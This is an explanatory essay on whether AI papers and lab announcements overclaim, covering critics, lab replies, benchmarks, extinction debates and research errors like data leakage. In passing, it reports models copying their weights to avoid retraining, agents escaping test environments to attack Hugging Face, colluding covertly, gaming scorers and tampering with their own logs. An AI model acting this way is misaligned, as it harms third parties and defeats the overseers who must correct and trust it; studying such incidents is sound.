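# Are hype and overclaiming pervasive in AI research papers and laboratory announcements?

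## What the critics of AI hype charge

AI hype is promotional language that inflates the novelty, importance or power of artificial intelligence. Complaints about it are nearly as old as the field, and they have grown louder since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 brought the field more money and public attention than it had ever had. Critics say that research papers and announcements from laboratories (the companies that develop leading AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) routinely claim more than their evidence supports. The laboratories and many researchers disagree, and say that the main claims have held up and that sceptics have often been proved wrong.

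Much of this dispute concerns overclaims. An overclaim is a claim stronger or broader than the evidence offered for it, whether or not it later proves true. There are four ways to make one:

- The result is incorrect. A model that detects disease in scans will look better than it is if scans of the same patients appear in both its training data and its test. Researchers call this data leakage, and surveys have found it in papers across many fields.
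- The result is not new. A program "solves" a problem whose solution was already in print.
- The result does not generalise. A model passes a bar exam, and its maker concludes that it can practise law.
- The description goes beyond the result. A company writes that its model "went rogue" when staff had left a test environment open to the internet.

These failings are independent. A proof can be correct and new but show little about how the system that produced it would handle office work.

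Most of the evidence in AI research takes the form of scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems, and a baseline is the existing method against which they compare a new one. Both leave room for overclaiming. For example, 90% accuracy at predicting which borrowers will repay a loan is unimpressive if 90% of borrowers repay anyway, because a rule that answers "yes" every time does just as well. A benchmark score is evidence about the tasks in the benchmark, and any broader claim needs its own support.

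### Narayanan and Kapoor: prediction as snake oil

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral student there, published *AI Snake Oil* in 2024. The book began with slides for a 2019 talk by Narayanan that went viral, according to Science News' *A new book tackles AI hype* (2024). Narayanan and Kapoor define snake oil as AI that "does not and cannot work as advertised". The New Republic's *AI Scams Are the Point* highlights this phrase and the book's main analogy, which imagines that English has only the word "vehicle" for bicycles, trucks and spacecraft. People would argue about the cost and safety of vehicles without noticing that they meant different machines, and swindlers would do well. Narayanan and Kapoor think the term "AI" has put the public in a similar position.

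Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor most want to restore the distinction between generative AI, which produces text or images, and predictive AI, which estimates what a person will do so that a bank, employer, insurer or school can act on the estimate. *Starting reading the AI Snake Oil*, a chapter outline from their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, credits generative AI with "huge strides" in the past decade. They criticise predictive AI most harshly, writing in their book that it "will likely never work" because human behaviour is inherently hard to predict. In *Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor*, a Princeton Engineering interview, Narayanan adds that predictive AI has "by far" the most impact on people's lives, although the public worries more about chatbots.

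Defenders of predictive tools reply that the tools should be compared with the loan officers or judges whose decisions they would inform. People forecast badly too, and a small improvement may be worth having even if the forecasts stay poor. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that predictive AI can find broad statistical patterns, so the disagreement is over how far those patterns justify decisions about individuals. A list of failed products also could not establish the claim "will likely never work", which depends on a view about how predictable lives are and could itself turn out to be an overclaim.

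They blame companies, researchers and journalists for hype. Companies have products to sell, researchers need publications and grants, and journalists need readers and often depend on companies for access. In the Princeton interview, they complain about news articles that use pictures of the Terminator to illustrate what are "essentially glorified Excel spreadsheets." Hype can grow without anyone lying, because each person only has to pass on a more exciting version of what the last one said.

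Since 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor have turned from exposing bad products to arguing about where AI is heading. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) presents "normal" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. The term includes major technologies, such as electricity and the internet. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species. They later wrote in their newsletter, by then renamed AI as Normal Technology, that the essay had become the most influential thing either had done and that a book-length version would follow in 2027.

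The newer argument bears on hype because it separates what a model can do from what a product does for its users. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divides the path from invention to economic effect into stages, from new methods to changes in how people and firms work. He stresses the "big gap between models and products". Testing a model does not establish whether a product built on it is useful. In February 2026 Narayanan, Kapoor and Stephan Rabanser followed up with work on measuring the gap between capability and reliability, which AI as Normal Technology's *At a glance* lists among the project's outputs.

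The essay has become a reference point for people on both sides. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, treats whether AI is normal as the fundamental question. A hostile reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), attributes the essay's popularity mostly to readers wanting it to be true, and argues that superintelligent AI would bring changes of a different order. Even if that reply is right about the essay's prediction, the point about models and products still holds, because a system can be extremely capable in tests and still be a poor product.

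### Bender and Hanna: the name as the sales pitch

Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, go further than Narayanan and Kapoor, who want people to distinguish between kinds of AI. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Hanna doubt that people should keep using the label "AI". They prefer to talk about automation and ask exactly which task someone wants to automate. They wrote the book during what they call "the AI hype bubble" to help the public and decision-makers resist this bubble and the next one.

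The critics' historical argument starts in 1955, when John McCarthy and three colleagues coined "artificial intelligence" in a funding proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Bender (2026), in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, calls it a marketing term even then. McCarthy's group needed one name for a mixed set of problems and wanted distance from cybernetics, Norbert Wiener's rival programme. The term now covers protein-structure prediction, game-playing, face matching, recommendation systems and chatbots. Bender argues that using one name for these separate systems, built for separate purposes, creates the illusion of a single thing that learns flexibly.

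Bender also makes a more technical complaint in the article, about the word "generalisation". It ordinarily means that a system works on data held back during its development. It can also mean that one type of algorithm works on many types of data, though each trained system is still specialised. Bender objects to a much bolder sense, in which a machine learns as flexibly as people do. Researchers have treated the size of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and the variety of tasks in SuperGLUE, a language benchmark, as stand-ins for this kind of generality. She argues that this has led to widespread, unsupported claims to have achieved "natural language understanding". Claims about capabilities extrapolate from finite test sets, and Bender holds that they remain unsupported until someone has a theory of how the system produces its answers.

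Chatbots make the problem worse because their use of language leads people to overestimate them. ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, followed simple rules, such as swapping "I" for "you", turning statements into questions and giving stock replies to certain keywords. Weizenbaum made it play a psychotherapist because that role demands almost no knowledge of the world, but users still took it for more than it was. Modern systems are far more fluent, and Bender and Hanna write that with language "it's difficult not to imagine some humanlike mind behind it", a line quoted in Walters's admiring review, *The ouroboros of hype* (2025). Bender and Hanna also class extinction warnings as hype and contrast them with harms that have already happened. One example is the arrest of Robert Williams in front of his daughters in Detroit in January 2020, after a face-recognition search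 wrongly matched his driving-licence photograph to footage of a thief.

A common reaction to *The AI Con*, even among people who also dislike hype, is that it dismisses too much. The economist Brad DeLong went to a panel on the book at Berkeley in October 2025, before reading it, and came away "very frustrated". In *Notes on the Berkeley "The AI Con" Book Launch Event*, DeLong (2025) calls the AI boom "ludicrous and delusional" and agrees with the panel on what AI is not, but complains that the speakers hardly tried to say what it is. If chatbots are only statistics about word order, it is astonishing that such statistics can do so much, and a sceptic should offer some explanation of why.

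Bender's claim that the systems are all purpose-built is also partly out of date. It holds for a protein-structure predictor or a chess engine, but not for current language models, since a single model translates, writes software and works on mathematics. This range weakens the argument that generality is an illusion produced by the label, though it does not show that such a model thinks.

Bender returned to the subject with Timnit Gebru, the founder of Hanna's institute, in "Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype", an essay published in MIT Technology Review on 22 September 2026. Gebru and Bender (2026) review several months of news. Anthropic claimed that its Claude Mythos model was better than most security experts at finding software flaws. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after which Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic and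 then OpenAI announced breakthroughs in mathematics. Gebru and Bender argue that specialists who looked closely at each case found something less impressive, tracing the break-ins to poor security practice and judging the mathematics less novel than the publicity suggested. They also object that phrases like "rogue model" advertise the software as powerful while shifting responsibility from the company to its product.

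The essay disputes the novelty of the mathematics and the way the break-ins were described. A reply on the break-ins comes from the political left, where many people use "criti-hype" to mean criticism that spreads inflated claims about a technology by taking them for granted. Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, published in Jacobin shortly before the essay, accepts that companies exaggerate. But Phillips points out that OpenAI's agents went onto the internet against explicit instructions, worked together and tried to hide what they had done. Lax security explains how the agents got out but not what they did next, and a company can be fully responsible for an incident that is also evidence of a capable and badly behaved system. The essay's verdict on the mathematics covers only the summer's results, since OpenAI published a far larger set two weeks later.

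### Gary Marcus: a forecaster's record

Unlike most of the critics, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, publishes predictions with deadlines, so readers can check his record. His *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, published at the start of that year, lists 17 forecasts made with high confidence, six with medium and two with low. The table shows how they had turned out by the end of 2025.

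| Forecast for 2025 | Confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human abilities | High | Hit |
| No system solves more than four of the tasks in a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage | High | Hit, by Marcus's own judgement |
| Little or no profit from AI models; chip makers do well | High | Hit |
| Very little US consumer regulation; much of the world looks to Europe | High | Partly; the second half is hard to test |
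| AI safety institutes have little legal authority | High | Hit |
| Unreliability, hallucinations (confident false statements) and reasoning errors persist (three items) | High | Three hits |
| Much-hyped AI agents stay unreliable outside narrow uses | High | Hit; coding was the main exception |
| No humanoid robot with broad household ability | High | Hit |
| OpenAI keeps previewing products long before release | High | Hit |
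| Few if any radiologists lose their jobs to AI | High | Hit |
| Driverless cars stay in a modest number of cities, mainly in the West | High | Partly; Chinese cities had large services too |
| Copyright lawsuits continue | High | Hit |
| Power use rises, with little openness about it | High | Hit |
| AI replaces less than 10% of the workforce | High | Hit |
| Marcus stands by three earlier predictions about OpenAI's o3 model | High | Not scored; restates a separate post |
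| No lasting technical lead; China and some European systems catch up | Medium | Partly; China closed much of the gap, Europe did not |
| Few companies or consumers adopt o3 widely, because of price and robustness | Medium | Unclear; OpenAI cut the price by 80% in June and moved users to GPT-5 in August |
| Corporate adoption stays tentative | Medium | Hit |
| Valuations of major AI companies may start to fall | Medium | Miss; OpenAI's roughly tripled |
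| OpenAI's video generator Sora still gets physics wrong | Medium | Hit |
| Neurosymbolic AI, which joins neural networks to explicit rules, becomes much more prominent | Medium | Partly; Marcus later wrote that it was "starting to rise" |
| A large cyberattack in which generative AI plays an important part | Low | Hit; Anthropic reported one in November |
| Possibly no "GPT-5 level" leap, as judged by community consensus | Low | Unclear; GPT-5 came out, but nobody measured the consensus |

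That makes 17 hits, four partial hits, one clear miss, two items too vague to settle and one left unscored. Marcus counts 16 of the 17 high-confidence items as correct in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, but doesn't say which one failed. Independent reporting supports some of the hits. Newport describes OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spending fourteen minutes failing to pick a value from a drop-down menu in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, and Lichtenberg (2025) cites an MIT survey in *'It's almost tragic'* in which 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Marcus also did much better than Elon Musk, who guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025.

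Marcus's score somewhat overstates his foresight, though, because about half of the items forecast that some existing state of affairs would "continue", and over a single year most things do. Several others, such as the persistence of hallucinations, would count as hits even if the problem had become much rarer. The forecasts that predicted a change did worse, and the misses he has admitted from earlier years follow the same pattern. He had doubted that OpenAI would raise another large round, and wrote that he had been "flat out wrong about investors". He also acknowledged that OpenAI had not come to look like WeWork, the office-rental company that collapsed, as he had suggested it might, and that the effects of AI-generated misinformation had been smaller than he feared. One of his predictions for 2026, that AI would become an issue in the US midterm elections, has held up. The *State of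 AI Report* (2026) records that opposition to data centres became a campaign issue and that critics of them won primaries.

Marcus made his best-known claim in a 2022 essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He argued that making neural networks larger would not by itself fix their trouble with facts and reasoning, and that the field needed to combine them with symbolic methods. The claim about size has some support, since laboratories now get much of their progress from other sources, such as training models to reason step by step and letting them use software tools. But many people read the title as a claim that progress was about to stall, and that was wrong. Marcus himself now writes that OpenAI's latest system "could be a legitimate step toward AGI".

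That remark comes from *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026), posted on 7 October 2026, the day after OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results from an unreleased model. Marcus does not dispute the proofs, but he objects that OpenAI did not disclose its procedure or the model's architecture, training or failure rate, and that its report "would never pass peer review". Without those facts, nobody can tell whether the system has general ability or relies on a clever use of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, in a field where software can verify each answer.

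The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who defends the results, addresses a different complaint, that they have no practical use. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) replies that people who harp on this do not understand how mathematical progress works, and he expects some of the ideas in the 372 papers to find uses once mathematicians have absorbed them. He also wants mathematicians to press AI companies to behave better. These positions are compatible because a reader can check a proof without knowing how a model found it, so OpenAI's silence does not make the results any less correct. The silence does make claims about generality harder to assess, since one success in two attempts would be much stronger evidence of general ability than one in ten thousand, even if the proof were the same.

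### Hype as a source of power

All of these critics treat hype as at least partly a problem of accuracy. In *Deconstructing AI Hype*, published in October, Ben Green of the University of Michigan and two colleagues argue that this is a mistake (Chowdhary, Zhang and Green, 2026). They define hype as speculative narratives that portray AI as transformative, inevitable and urgently necessary. In their view, these narratives do harm by concentrating power and resources in the AI industry, spreading AI quickly across sectors, and depriving the public of any say over its direction. They therefore think the usual remedy, teaching people what AI can and cannot do, fails to address the problem. They recommend contestation instead, which means undermining the legitimacy of those who spread hype and organising to pursue other paths for the technology.

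An earlier essay, *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, takes a similar line. It accepts that marketing departments and journalists spread constant misinformation, but calls rebutting it "largely orthogonal" to the most pressing issues. This is a reasonable argument against relying on fact-checking to restrain the industry. An accurate announcement can still help a company raise billions or persuade a government not to intervene, and may do so better than a false one. But accuracy still matters to a hospital choosing a diagnostic tool or a legislator deciding whether AI is dangerous enough to regulate, because both have to know whether the technology works. The charge that companies sell AI as "urgently necessary" also depends partly on whether AI is urgently necessary.

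### The argument from history

Critics often add that AI has been overhyped before. In 1958 the US Navy presented the perceptron, an early neural network devised by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, and newspapers reported that such machines would one day walk, talk, see and even be aware of their own existence. Bender recounts that the United States cut funding after a critical report on machine translation in 1966, and that Britain did the same after James Lighthill's report on AI in 1973. Both reports found great enthusiasm and lacklustre results. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within about five years, a forecast that Marcus calls "infamous". This record is a good reason to ask for evidence before believing the next announcement, but it cannot show that a present claim is false,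 because that claim comes with its own evidence. The 1958 publicity was an overclaim, but neural networks descended from the perceptron now recognise images and hold conversations, which is a good part of what was promised.

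## How laboratories and other researchers reply

People who defend the laboratories argue that the large claims about AI have mostly come true, that laboratories publish bad news about their own models, and that laboratory leaders have tried to calm expectations. They seldom claim that every announcement has been fair. Many researchers also reject the charge that warnings of human extinction are a form of advertising.

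### Capabilities that arrived

In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls sceptics who would discuss powerful AI only as a hypothetical in which someone "magically" found billions of dollars of computing power and "magically" got rid of hallucinations. Companies later found the money, but hallucinations have been harder to eliminate.

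Test scores are better evidence than memories of old arguments. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) and *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) give the starting scores for two of the measures below. The later scores come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The time horizons come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

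| Measure | Earlier result | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam: difficult questions from many academic disciplines | 8% (early 2025) | 74.2%, with tools |
| Remote Labor Index: share of real freelance projects done at least as well as a professional did them | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% |
| Time horizon: length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time | About 1 hour (March 2025) | Up to 27 hours |

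The exam figures are not fully comparable, because the early models had no tools such as web search. METR's tasks have also changed. METR (2026) explained in a progress report that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so it had to add longer ones as models improved. The Remote Labor Index is the most useful of the three here, because it partly addresses the complaint that a model can do well in tests and still make a poor product. It uses projects that clients paid for, and the best model still fails on more than half of them.

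Progress has also sped up. METR used to estimate that time horizons doubled every seven months, and it now estimates 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase each year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from earlier in 2026, had already estimated about tenfold growth a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, but no slowdown had appeared by November.

How far these gains generalise is less clear. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, found the acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics. Both are easy to train models on because software can check the answers, and the group cautions that AI progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. METR's tasks are also mostly software tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to people sharing the time-horizon chart as though it showed that AI will soon replace a large share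 of office workers. A model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a person 27 hours, but an employer may need it to succeed nearly always.

Later success also doesn't make an earlier claim well supported. Suppose a company had told customers in October 2025 that its agent could take over a freelancer's work. A customer who believed this would have got an acceptable result from about one project in forty. The claim would have been an overclaim then, even though agents scored well enough by November 2026 to make it much closer to true.

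The record is strong evidence against the claim that current methods could never produce such abilities. It is also a reason to take the laboratories' next forecast more seriously, as long as the failed forecasts are counted too. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later this was true at some companies at most, including Anthropic by Amodei's account. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so Amodei was right about the direction but wrong about the date, which would have mattered to anyone who had planned around it.

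### What laboratories disclose

Laboratories often disclose their models' bad behaviour, which a company that only wanted to impress people would keep quiet about. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4, when led to believe that a hostile actor would retrain it, tried to copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to safety. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, Anthropic found in 2026 that several Claude models had broken into three organisations from test environments that were supposed to be sealed off. One of the models had tried to access money without permission.

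Laboratories also let outside researchers test their models. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review the model's written reasoning, which exposed many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading. The answers increased METR's confidence, though METR was relying on OpenAI's own account.

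The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 went much further. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI on terms described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and twice invited them back when they found gaps in the data. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing on OpenAI's models.

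OpenAI also chose the dates under investigation and could remove any non-public information from the report. The agreed scope left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators could not query the main model involved. They admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their findings, and say that OpenAI made no unexplained cuts that mattered to their conclusions.

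Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks such arrangements favour the company. In PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), she objects that METR worked from messages and written reasoning without the system logs. She wants compulsory audits like those in aviation and nuclear power, in which the company neither picks the auditor nor decides what the auditor sees. METR also wants more than it got, and The Decoder reports that it has called for investigations that trace misbehaviour back to particular training runs, which could take weeks or months. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, points in Fortune (2026) to the "resident examiners" whom regulators place inside large banks.

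Even a released model can be hard for outsiders to test. Anthropic's safeguards made Claude Fable 5 refuse 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. The model still scored 53%, a record at the time, but its ranking on some other tests fell sharply when the testers counted refusals as failures.

The disclosures are therefore good evidence that the laboratories don't hide everything, but weaker evidence about how often models misbehave, because outsiders see only the cases that a company found, investigated and decided to publish.

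### Leaders who disown hype

The heads of the three best-known laboratories have all complained about hype. In spring 2024 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told the Financial Times that the money pouring into AI had brought "a whole attendant bunch of hype and maybe some grifting". In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that the company had said little about AI's benefits partly to avoid sounding like propagandists, and he criticised AI leaders who talk like prophets. On 20 January 2025, after rumours of an imminent breakthrough, Sam Altman of OpenAI told people to "cut your expectations 100x", saying that the company had not built AGI and would not release it the next month.

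Their forecasts are less modest. Two weeks before that post, Altman wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI". Amodei predicts in his essay that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, and eliminate most cancer. In April 2025 Hassabis told the American television programme *60 Minutes* that the end of disease might be within reach in the next decade or so. The Free Press Journal reported that by October 2026 he expected AGI within two to three years.

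The forecasts of cures have met particular resistance, and The Information reported in August 2026 that scientists dispute them. A drug has to go through trials in people, which take years however quickly a model suggests the molecule. Amodei anticipated this objection in his essay, arguing that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so a very effective drug would need less testing. That may be right for some diseases, but a trial of whether a treatment prevents dementia or extends life still has to wait for the patients to age.

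These leaders aren't strictly contradicting themselves, since someone can believe that AGI is a few years away and that it won't arrive next month. But Altman's warning concerned a rumour that OpenAI would have failed to live up to within weeks, so he had little to lose by denying it. A forecast about the next decade can't be proved wrong that soon, and it can raise money in the meantime.

### Are extinction warnings advertising?

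The same leaders have also said that AI might kill everyone, and many critics see this as another sales technique. Common Dreams quotes a 2015 remark in which Altman linked the danger to business, saying that AI would probably destroy the world but would produce some "great companies" first.

In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour classes extinction warnings as "criti-hype", a term that Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined. He argues that the warnings imply that a machine powerful enough to end the human race is worth an extraordinary investment, and that careful people had better build it before careless ones do. Seymour accepts that those who give the warnings usually believe them, but he thinks they are mistaken about whether AI has goals. Researchers may say that a language model "wants" something because this helps them predict its output, but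 in his view it has no more goals than a thermostat, and stories of AI takeover treat a figure of speech as a real cause.

In an interview published as Goodman (2026), *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, Timnit Gebru argues that AI executives market faulty systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" and lobby to regulate themselves so that they can avoid liability under existing law. The interview followed a White House ceremony at which the heads of several AI companies signed voluntary safety standards.

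Critics also say that the warnings distract from harm that AI is already doing. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic argues that exaggerating what AI can do has encouraged armies and hospitals to use it before it is ready. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested whether such warnings distract people, using online experiments with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about them but no less worried about present problems such as bias and misinformation. The experiments measured public opinion, so they do not show whether politicians or funders neglect present harms.

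Safety researchers mainly reply that many of the people giving these warnings have nothing to sell. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Canadian parliamentarians that the theory of a corporate publicity stunt is "demonstrably false", because the concerns are decades old and predate OpenAI and Anthropic. In the same testimony, published by openparliament.ca, Krueger acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. Academics did some of the technical work behind the concerns. Alex Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, was the lead author of a 2021 proof that in many simple environments, most goals reward an agent for keeping its options open, a basic form of seeking power. Turner later cautioned that people were reading too much into the result.

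Others had worked at the companies and left. Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and in 2025 signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, left OpenAI in 2021 to found a non-profit. He said in November 2026 that he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, though he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them.

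The sales-pitch theory also doesn't easily explain why employees would ask someone to slow their employers down. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 people at the leading companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team there, backed Coxon and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. He also said the company has no concrete plan for controlling its future product, which investors don't usually want to hear.

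The advertising theory therefore fails as a general explanation of why people give these warnings, though it better explains their effects. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* discusses Anthropic's warnings alongside the tens of billions of dollars it has raised. A sincere warning can help sell a product, but that doesn't settle whether the warning is true.

Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgement, and there are no past cases from which to calculate it. Presenting such a number as a finding would be an overclaim, and so would confidently asserting that the risk is zero.

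### The Hugging Face break-in

The two sides disagree most clearly about what happened at Hugging Face. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. According to METR's investigation, about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test. They tried to find out how the scoring worked so that they could fake a pass, and some tampered with the records of their own actions. Their written reasoning identified the attack as outside their task.

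Khlaaf regards this as negligence because OpenAI trained models to attack computer systems, put them in an insecure environment, and failed to monitor them. She adds that companies train agents to cooperate, and that the agents' dramatic messages may simply imitate old hacker forums. Like Gebru and Bender, she objects to talk of models "going rogue". Gebru mocked the phrase to WIRED by asking "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" (quoted in Moskovitz, 2026), a comparison that places responsibility on the people who built the models.

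Some people went further and called the episode a marketing stunt. Casey Newton, a technology journalist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, calls that idea "ridiculous" in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. OpenAI's models attacked one of the company's partners, OpenAI failed to notice for days, and the police became involved. OpenAI later said it had paused training for two weeks, Fortune reported in August. Newton finds it more plausible that OpenAI gains by presenting a security failure as proof of its models' power, but he doubts the gain is worth the damage.

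METR's findings don't fully fit Khlaaf's account. She says that OpenAI set an impossible task "just to see what happens", but METR found that the impossible tasks were an accident. Training agents to cooperate also doesn't fully explain why agents meant to be separate built their own way to communicate, or why some gave up their chance of passing to gather information for the others. Seymour's thermostat is a poor comparison for this behaviour. A chess program may not "want" to win in any deep sense, but it still finds the moves that beat its opponent. An agent that pursues a passing score in the same way can do damage whether or not it has an inner life.

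Some of the alarm went beyond the evidence too. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that, compared with the cheating of six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a "full-blown AI takeover". METR's report documents large-scale coordination and deception aimed at an automated scorer. It did not examine whether the agents would have done anything more harmful, so it cannot be used to measure how close they were to a takeover. Cotra presented the figure as a feeling, but it was widely repeated as a headline figure.

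As Phillips argued in Jacobin, negligence and dangerous capability are compatible explanations. Each also makes the other worse. Careless operators are at fault however dangerous their system is, but a more dangerous system can do much more harm. Khlaaf's own comparison with Chernobyl supports this point. The reactor had no intentions and its operators were at fault, but it was still a dangerous machine that needed strict rules.

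The real disagreement is about what would happen if a laboratory took proper precautions. Khlaaf believes that basic security would easily have prevented the break-in, and OpenAI has admitted that it neglected such measures. The Center for AI Safety expects that, by default, models' abilities will improve faster than security, in which case good security would only delay break-ins. We can't tell from July's events which view is right, because the security was poor. A similar escape from a well-secured and closely watched system would be strong evidence for the Center's view.

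## Whether research papers claim more than they show

Research papers are easier to check than a break-in at OpenAI, which outsiders can examine only as far as the company allows. Anyone with the data, the code and enough time can repeat a paper's work. Several groups have done this for hundreds or thousands of papers. They found many overclaims, but some of their methods can't measure how common overclaims are.

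### Data leakage

A test is fair only if the model has had no access to the answers. Data leakage breaks this rule, and it can arise in several ways:

- The researchers have no separate test set and score the model on the examples it learned from.
- The training data and the test share cases, either exact duplicates or related ones like the scans mentioned earlier.
- One of the inputs gives the answer away. One study predicted which patients had high blood pressure from data that included whether they took drugs for it.
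- The model learns from the future, for example by training on data from 2015 and then "predicting" events in 2010.

Suppose a model gets 70% of unfamiliar cases right, but 30% of the test cases are duplicates of training cases that it has memorised. It will get all the duplicates right, so its reported score will be 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 70 = 79%. When a hospital uses the model on new patients, its accuracy will fall to 70%.

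Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews of leakage errors in 17 fields that use machine learning. They counted 294 affected papers, down from 329 in an earlier preprint. The latest table on their website, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, lists 648 papers in 30 fields as of May 2024.

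These totals don't show how common the errors are, because Kapoor and Narayanan started from reviews that had already found errors. A field whose papers passed inspection would not appear on their list. The individual reviews do give rates for the papers they covered, but these vary widely. A review in law found problems in 156 of 171 papers, while one in neuroimaging found them in 18 of 122. The true total is probably much higher than 648, because most reviewers read the papers but not the code. In AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that medical fields dominate the list because medical researchers look harder for mistakes. They also stress on the website that a failure of this kind means the evidence for a claim falls short, not that the claim is wrong.

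Kapoor and Narayanan's own test case was the prediction of civil wars. Several papers in leading political science journals had claimed that complex machine learning models were far better at this than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. They found 12 papers on the subject that shared their complete code and data. Four contained errors, and they were the only four that claimed machine learning was superior. One paper filled in missing values using the training and test data together, which leaked information from the test set into training. Another included stand-ins for the outcome among its inputs. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared in three papers. In the fourth, it shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Twelve papers is a small sample, but the case shows that leakage can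 produce a field's main finding and not just inflate it.

### Weak baselines

A paper can also exaggerate a new method's advantage by comparing it with a poor alternative, or "weak baseline". McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, looked for every paper that used machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow and compared the method's speed with that of a standard one. They left out papers on one popular technique that was already known to be slow. Of the 76 papers that claimed to beat the standard method, 60 (79%) had used a weak baseline.

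McGreivy and Hakim judged each comparison by two rules. First, both methods must be equally accurate or take equally long. A conventional solver can run much faster if it is allowed to be less precise, so it is unfair to compare its time for a very precise answer with a neural network's time for a rough one. Second, the conventional method must be efficient. When they reran ten of the papers' comparisons with stronger baselines, the conventional method won seven. In nine of the ten, the stronger baseline was at least 100 times faster than the original.

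Researchers also seldom publish failures. Only four of the 82 papers in the review reported that machine learning did worse. McGreivy admits in *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype* that he contributed to this problem as a doctoral student. He spent weeks failing to make a celebrated method work on simple equations, then presented the failure only on a poster at an obscure conference.

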